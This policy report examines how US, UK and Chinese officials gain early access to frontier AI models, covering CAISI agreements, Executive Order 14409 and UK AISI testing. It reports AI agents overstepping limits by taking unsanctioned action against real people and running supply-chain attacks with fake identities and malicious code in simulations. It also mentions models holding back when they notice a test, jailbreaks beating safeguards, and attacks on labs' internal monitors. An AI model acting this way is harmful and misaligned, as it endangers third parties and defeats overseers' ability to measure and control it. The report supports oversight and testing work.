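Officials can learn about a lab's plans early by questioning its chip purchases, because a lab that has to justify an order may have to say what it intends to train. In August 2025 Reuters reported that officials had summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance to ask why they were buying Nvidia's H20, which the US had only recently allowed back into China. The next month, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration of China told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. Officials would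 not learn about smuggled chips or computing rented abroad this way.

### How much the party-state can see

There is a strong legal argument that the party-state can see whatever it wants. The National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and a Chinese company has little prospect of refusing a serious demand. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can summon a company or order a product off the market without a court's permission.

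The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot shows that this power is strong but that officials may use it late. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese labs of secretly collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges, more than 151 million of them from Alibaba, and said Moonshot had forwarded its customers' questions to Claude without telling them. CAC then summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials also visited both companies' offices and interviewed executives, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The officials worried that military, police and business data had reached an American company. These accounts of the government's response all rely on unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek,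 Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, and neither company had commented publicly when the story broke.

If the reports are right, CAC got into the labs within two weeks, but only after a foreign competitor had published the allegations. CAC had apparently not learned from its own filings that questions typed into a Chinese chatbot were going to an American one. Two days before Anthropic's report, US agencies had suggested that Beijing may have known about the copying of American models. That could also be true, because another Chinese agency might have known about the copying while CAC did not know about the customers' data.

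Responsibility for the labs is divided among several agencies. CAC reviews services, the Ministry of Commerce handles technology exports, and the state planning agency reviews foreign investment. In April 2026, the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore the previous summer. According to 荣, the government began investigating less than two weeks after the deal became public. Officials may have been watching the company earlier, but they did not stop its move to Singapore.

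Chinese researchers have called the management of the export list "weak", opaque and slow, according to a summary on the site Personal Learnings. A shortage of technical staff would help explain this and the filing system's heavy reliance on companies' own assessments, but CAC does not publish how many of its staff can examine a frontier model. The evidence fits a state that can get almost any particular fact from a lab once it knows what to ask, but that may have no routine way of learning about a model the lab keeps internal.

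## How US agencies test models before release

US law, unlike China's filing rules, does not require a company to let officials examine a model before its release. The main American labs allow it by agreement, and a small center in the Commerce Department has tested their models under these agreements since 2024. In June 2026, an executive order set up a second process, which security agencies lead. Most of its details are secret.

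### Access by agreement

The center began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements promising it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public access to the test results and did not cover some frontier labs.

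In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department said the center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and would lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. In fall 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

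On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Neither round of agreements included Meta.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that officials see some models before the public does. But the announcement does not name the models or give results. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the number of pre-release tests could be well below 40.

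NIST says evaluators from across the government may join a test, and that a group of national security specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. An official at another agency who wants to see a test's results could start by asking whether their agency has a member on the taskforce.

The Commerce Department's page about the May agreements disappeared within a week. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the link first returned an error message and later led to the center's website.

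### Executive Order 14409

The second process grew out of alarm in April 2026 at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed on June 2 was scaled back, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the signed order gives it up to 30 (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

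Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with five steps:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development passes the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
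4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come weeks before the public release, so the government could get a covered model more than 30 days before ordinary customers do. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that allowed three days of testing would still fit the wording. Participation is also voluntary. The order says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

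The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology or AI research but ordinary at breaking into computers would not meet the order's definition. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA lead the work. They consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, whose center, CAISI, already had agreements with five labs. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group the job CAISI was already doing.

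The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the August 1 deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials previewed it to selected companies, which generally did not include smaller or open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

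It was still unpublished in mid-October. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question became pressing after Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

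*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out. De Mooy compares this with export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government has long published the technical thresholds while keeping its assessment methods secret. A published threshold would also help officials in other agencies work out which models the NSA had probably examined.

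### What testers get, and what they can learn from it

"Access to a model" can mean several things, and a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the testers had.

Outside testers usually send a model tasks and read its responses through an interface. This is enough to test whether the model can break into a practice network. But the model runs on the company's computers, so the company may be able to read the testers' questions, or could change the model partway through the test. Exposing the questions is a serious problem for secret subjects, because a good question about nuclear weapons may itself be classified.

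Testers who have a model's weights can run it on government machines, where the company can't see what they do. They can also retrain it briefly to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, and study its internal activity. But they need enough chips to run the model, and they have to protect another copy of it. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems targets. NIST says the May agreements support testing in classified environments, but it doesn't say whether any lab hands over its weights.

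Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards and one without, particularly for a product like Fable 5 that relies on an older model for some answers. The version without safeguards shows the most the model could do for someone who stole it or tricked it out of refusing, and the version customers get shows how hard it is to trick. According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't.

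Testing an early version gives officials more warning, but the company may keep training the model for weeks, so the score is best read as a minimum. Testing a near-final version gives a more accurate score, but by then the company has planned the launch and has little room to change anything. Testers should record which version they had and ask whether training continued afterwards.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. Testers with the full text can distinguish a model that tried to break into a server and failed from one that noticed it was in a test and held back, which would otherwise both look like failures. But the text is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer, so the model may have held back even if the text shows no sign of it.

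Testers can also ask how much computation the model's training took, what data went in and which behavior the company rewarded. Some of these details affect how testers should interpret the results, since a high score means little if the training data included the test questions. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the new framework to face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the company's own attempts to make it misbehave. Testers would still be relying on the company's word, but its answers are the only part of a test that deals with the training run itself.

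### What the published tests found

The most detailed public reports on unreleased American models date from late 2024, when the US and British institutes tested two models together.

| Model | When the test took place | What testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release, 2024 | Asked it to improve other AI models, on a scale where 100% is the most that people had achieved | 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model tested |
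| OpenAI's o1 | Before release, 2024 | Gave it 40 public hacking challenges | Solved 45%, against 35% for the best earlier model tested |
| DeepSeek's R1-0528 | After release, 2025 | Made openly malicious requests, using a common trick to get around safeguards | Complied with 94%, against 8% for US models |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | After release, July 2026 | Asked it to exploit software flaws in 41 tasks | No full exploits; leading US models managed 20 |
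| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | After release, July 2026 | Asked it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Succeeded in one of ten attempts |

The American testers also used publicly known tricks to try to get past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and succeeded in most cases. That was useful to learn before release, although the same tricks worked on other companies' models at the time.

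The 2026 results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It appeared before Moonshot had published K3's weights, so the testers presumably used the same interface as ordinary customers. A full exploit in the first test meant getting the target computer to run the attacker's code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also achieved no full exploits.

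For the second test, the evaluators built a deliberately vulnerable network of four connected parts and gave K3 a way in, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Nobody was defending the network. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete such an attack, but ten attempts are too few to show how often. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

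Officials can use these tests to compare different countries' models. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found in November 2025 that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI did not need Moonshot's cooperation because anyone could download the model.

The results of the center's tests of American models are much harder to judge. In 2025 OpenAI said the center had discovered two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A year later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. Outsiders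 cannot tell whether the center found nothing in these models, did not test their safeguards, or reported its findings in confidence.

### Why one test says little about the lab

Suppose the center finds that a lab's new model solves 60% of its hacking tasks, up from 40% for the last one. The lab may have used ten times as much computation in training, found better data, trained the model for longer with rewards on similar tasks, or let it think for longer before answering. The score doesn't show which of these happened, though each would suggest something different about the lab's next model. It also doesn't show whether a larger training run is already under way.

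A test of a finished model shows even less about how the lab uses AI. The score would be the same whether ten engineers used the model or ten thousand copies of it wrote the lab's code unsupervised. For example, the July break-in at Hugging Face depended on how OpenAI isolated copies of an unreleased model and how its staff responded to an alert, and a review of OpenAI's next product would not have covered either.

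The timing in Executive Order 14409 makes the problem worse, because the 30 days count back from the date the developer plans to release the model to partners. By then, staff may have been using it for months. If the lab plans to keep the model to itself, there is no date to count back from. The clause that lets a developer ask about a model "under development" could bring in officials earlier, but only if the developer chooses to ask.

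Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that outside experts should audit the whole company. A lab produces many models, and Ball expects that their weights may one day change weekly, daily or even continuously, which would leave no finished model to test. Much of the risk also lies in how a lab uses its models internally and makes decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, likewise recommends that audits cover internal deployment, information security and safety decisions. De Mooy adds that risks can come from several models working together, which testing each one separately would miss.

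In early December 2026, the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Signatories of the White House Accord had already promised to work with such auditors. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the labs and having them test models before internal use as well as before release. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

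Until something like that passes, the testers can learn more from their existing access by asking the company, with each test, whether the model is the most capable one it has, when employees started using it and for what, and whether a successor is already in training. The company has no obligation to answer, but a refusal would be worth recording.

### Budget, directors and publication

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 a year, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. They would have to keep up with five American labs, which each release several models a year, and with the Chinese labs.

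Under a proposal for mandatory tests by the center, a developer could release its model once a deadline had passed, even if the center had not finished testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains in a comment on the proposal that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the center's capacity to test. The same is true of a voluntary 30-day window. If the testers need three weeks to prepare their tools, they have nine days left to use them.

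The center has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since. Ball writes that staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not communicate with other agencies. If so, the government's main testers were not working when Mythos made their work urgent.

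In June, officials told the center to stop publishing reports on its tests while the agencies put the new order into effect. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and that the center was expected to continue testing internally. The ban was evidently not complete, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, though K3 was a Chinese model that the public could already use. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained in August that the center had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

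Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, also objected. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, he argued that published results help researchers and businesses avoid unsafe models, and asked that the center be free to publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It is reasonable to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help someone repeat it. But that risk does not explain why officials could not publish which models the center had tested and when.

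Control of the center has been moving toward the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By early November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting may leave few records, so a congressional committee trying to learn who had seen a test result might have to ask people rather than request documents.

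### Secret licensing, or more weight for the testers

Critics think the voluntary system is already a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites two cases from June and July. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for 19 days. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" on July 8.

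According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI complied but objected to making such an arrangement "the long-term default". OpenAI had just seen a competitor's models go offline and could hardly treat such a request as optional, so the critics are right about how the system worked that summer. But both cases came before the agencies finished the framework in August. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it made the process more predictable or just wrote down the same practice. In December, Hashim and colleagues still described the administration's approach as one in which models need approval.

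A de facto licensing requirement has mixed effects for officials who want information. A lab that needs approval has a strong reason to show the government its model, but it also has a reason to prepare that model carefully for the test and to say nothing about models it doesn't plan to release.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute test results to please the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related concern about the NSA, whose director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on money from the labs, assess models first and leave the final decision to the government. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed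 a finding, but a change would be very hard to detect while the reports stay unpublished.

Supporters of moving the center closer to the White House expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. This reasoning is plausible, since test results are of little use if they reach the people deciding on a release a week late.

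There is also a good case for involving the security agencies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computing that no private company can match. A private tester can check whether a model explains textbook virology, but only someone with access to secret material can safely judge whether it has worked out weapons details that textbooks omit. Budd wants the NSA and the center to work together for similar reasons.

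The order came with no new funding, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the center's allocation was still $10 million in November. If the White House wants the center to have more influence, the next budget request should show an increase.

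## How the UK's AI Security Institute gets early access

No British law lets officials inspect an American AI lab, yet the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many American models before their release. It also publishes much more about them than the US center does. Like the center, AISI depends on the labs' agreement, but it has the additional problem that the US government can ask the labs not to cooperate. This became obvious in September 2026.

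### From summit promises to regular tests

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and set up the institute. At the summit, several governments and leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding, and it did not specify which version of a model a government would get or for how long.

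The labs were slow to give the institute early access. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, testing of unreleased models had begun by February 2024. But Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major lab allowing anything close to pre-release testing. That same month, the British and American governments agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Access improved later that year, when the two countries' institutes together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

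AISI has since made further arrangements with companies, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The labs presumably cooperate because AISI's specialists find flaws they can fix before launch, and because they can point to a government test when customers or legislators ask about safety.

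AISI also has about eight times the US center's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year. It had about 30 technical staff in 2024 and more than 100 by 2025, while the US center's budget would pay for at most about 40 people.

### Three recent tests

AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in April 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI tested the model on "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level capture the flag challenges (Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*).

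A month later AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The model's name had not changed, and an official who relied on the April results in May would have underestimated it.

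The second test concerned what a model does without being told to. AISI had a particular reason to look into this, because its own work had shown that a government can cause an incident by testing dangerous models. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In a later analysis, AISI said the model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that a target depends on.

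AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, using a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, so that no action could reach a real system. The testers turned off the filters that normally block hacking and asked the model only to complete a hacking evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It did so in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Among other things, it created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The filters might have stopped some of this in ordinary use, so the 29.2% figure measures how often the model attempted such attacks in these scenarios, not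 how often customers would see them.

In the third test, AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, again without the hacking safeguards. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test network, Zero Energy, as having no planted way in, unlike AISI's earlier test networks. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

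Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate starts at about 74%. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the testing, so the technical report is the place to check the exact times.

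The length of access matters because a government with only brief access may report that a model cannot do something when the model only needed more time. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took more than a day, so testers who stopped every run after a day would have counted those successes as failures. AISI has found more generally that agents' scores change when it lets them use more computation.

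Early access also gives the company time to change the model. SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological risks, got GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, two weeks before AISI began its Zero Energy runs. An early version with the outer filters off rarely refused requests about evading DNA order screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a version that refused all such requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Zero Energy testing ended four days before launch, so OpenAI would have had little time to make a similar fix.

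The public learned of the Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was released, and of the supply-chain results more than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra was released. OpenAI publishes some of AISI's findings sooner in its documents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has sections on AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily others can monitor it.

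### What repeated access teaches

AISI's tests show what each model can do. Because it has given similar tests to successive models since 2023, AISI can also estimate how fast they are improving and notice when the pace changes.

The AI Security Institute published its first public account of trends in AI progress, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models and shared the results mainly within government and with the companies (AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). So for two years British officials had information about AI progress that legislators and the public mostly lacked.

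AISI measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or growth of nearly six times a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A government that planned its cyber defenses on the November estimate would have been badly behind within a year.

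AISI can also estimate how long a dangerous ability stays limited to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In 2026 it found that the hacking skills of recent open models matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds, an official who sees a worrying result for a closed model has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

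The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI safeguards are improving but that testers found a way around them in every system they tried.

Like single tests, these trends describe models rather than labs, but AISI has also looked a little further inside labs than a normal product test does. In July 2026 it described attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, the systems meant to catch AI agents misbehaving inside the lab. Such attacks teach testers something about how a company supervises its own AI, and that supervision was the weak point in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

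### The US asks to go first

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organizations without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week, so Britain still had some access. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

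AISI could have used the public version, Fable 5.1, like any other customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says this is the same model as Mythos 5.1, but Fable's stricter safeguards would probably have blocked many of AISI's hacking tasks.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

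If a model can find flaws in government networks, it is reasonable for the government to want to fix them before more people have the model, even people in a friendly country. But the 2024 agreement between the two institutes had promised joint tests and shared access, and an ally that has to wait may get the model only days before launch, or afterwards. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

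The request was formally voluntary, but the labs had reason to take it seriously. The Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models offline in June. In August, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which organizations could use the most advanced models, a choice the labs had previously made (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the restriction, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. A month later AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which is better evidence that access had resumed.

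| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI get it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | September 1, to US organizations | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22 | Reportedly not, because of the US request |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Yes |

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. AISI's publications up to late October include an analysis of Mythos 5 but no test of Mythos 5.1.

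### Access that rests on goodwill

Britain lost its early access after a third party made a request and the labs apparently complied. No company openly refused access, and AISI had no contract or statute to invoke. The public found out from newspapers. Officials in any country with a voluntary arrangement should therefore ask who else could stop it, and whether the lab has agreed to disclose it if that happens.

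A British law requiring access might not have helped much. Countries usually regulate foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in their markets, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. If the US had used export controls instead of a request, a British duty to hand over the model would have forced Anthropic to break either US or British law. A more modest law could still require any lab that sells in Britain to tell AISI when it has a stronger model that the institute has not tested, and to explain why not.

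Voluntary cooperation has also given AISI unreleased models with their safeguards off, which none of the American state laws gives an official. If a statute specified what labs had to provide, their lawyers might advise them to provide nothing more. When access did stop, diplomacy seems to have restored it within weeks, much faster than a legislature could have acted. But access could stop again with the next model, perhaps one that matters more.

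### British plans for rules

Labour promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed his own, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Jones, the bill would outlaw building superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to watch for and limit systems that might lead to it. To spot such systems, officials would need information that they cannot currently require labs to provide. But bills like this seldom become law without the government's support.

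The government has put international agreement first. In October it was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact's subjects include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

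A G20 compact could cover almost every frontier lab because the G20 includes both the US and China. But it would need the consent of both governments, and probably national laws before any lab had to disclose anything. AISI's access is therefore likely to remain voluntary for at least the next year.

### Other countries' institutes

There is little public evidence that other national institutes regularly get American models before release. AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work on testing methods and share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety that June. An international network of institutes met in Seoul in July to discuss good practice in evaluation. Unlike AISI's summary of the 2024 agreement with the US, its summaries of these arrangements do not mention sharing access to models. Most governments outside the US,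 Britain and China therefore probably learn about a new American model from AISI's reports, the company's own documents or, in the EU, filings to the AI Office.

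## What officials learn from meetings, contracts and employees

Officials often learn about a lab's plans and concerns by talking to the people who work there. They can learn things this way earlier than they would through legally required disclosures, but the company usually decides who talks to them and about what. Employees who talk without permission are the exception, and the law only partly protects them.

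### Briefings before a release

The best-documented briefing concerns Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. On April 7 the company announced it would let selected organizations use Mythos to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company got the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On April 17 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. According to news reports from around that time, the NSA and NASA were starting to deploy it.

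Anthropic briefed government agencies on Mythos before outsiders had the model, which gave the agencies a chance to prepare. No federal law required the company to tell officials anything about Mythos, and it was suing the government at the time. The court's account, which is based on Anthropic's undisputed evidence, does not identify the agencies or describe what Anthropic told them.

In a briefing, officials can ask about things that reporting forms don't cover, such as why a company is nervous about a model. But the company chooses which facts to present, and it may want something in return. In April, for example, Anthropic had just lost its federal business and had good reason to be helpful. Officials should ask for the test results behind a company's claims.

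Which officials attended a meeting partly determines who can later find out what the company said. Journalists and the public can request an agency's notes under the Freedom of Information Act, although the agency may withhold trade secrets. Notes taken by the president's immediate staff are presidential records, which the public cannot request until five years after the president leaves office. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc". A legislator who wants to know what a lab told the White House may have more success asking the lab.

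### Threat reports and security clearances

Labs also tell agencies about people who misuse their models. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It spent about ten days mapping the campaign and contacted the authorities while it investigated. The public heard about it in November. Reports like this can be detailed because the company can see the attackers' accounts and prompts. But they describe what customers did with a released model, so an agency could read many of them without learning that the lab had started a new training run.

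A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level after the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted it for 18 months. This kind of vetting covers a company's owners, foreign investors and debts, and the backgrounds of key managers. Afterwards the company must report changes in ownership or management, and suspicious approaches to cleared staff. The counterintelligence agency may therefore know more than any AI regulator about who controls a lab, even if it knows little about the lab's research.

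Employees can hold clearances too, which lets them hear classified warnings that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal model weights, or discuss weapons questions with government scientists. The clearance obliges them to protect the government's secrets, but not to share their employer's secrets with the government.

### What a customer agency sees

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Outsiders know how this arrangement worked mainly because the two sides later went to court.

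According to the Northern District of California order, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model Anthropic offered for the Pentagon's systems before approving it for use. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its responses with people's responses and with a baseline. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down, or see the prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave them.

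The Pentagon therefore knew much more than Anthropic did about how Claude behaved when the military used it. But it could see about as little of the company itself as any other tester, and nothing in the order suggests that it could observe the next training run or the models Anthropic's engineers were using.

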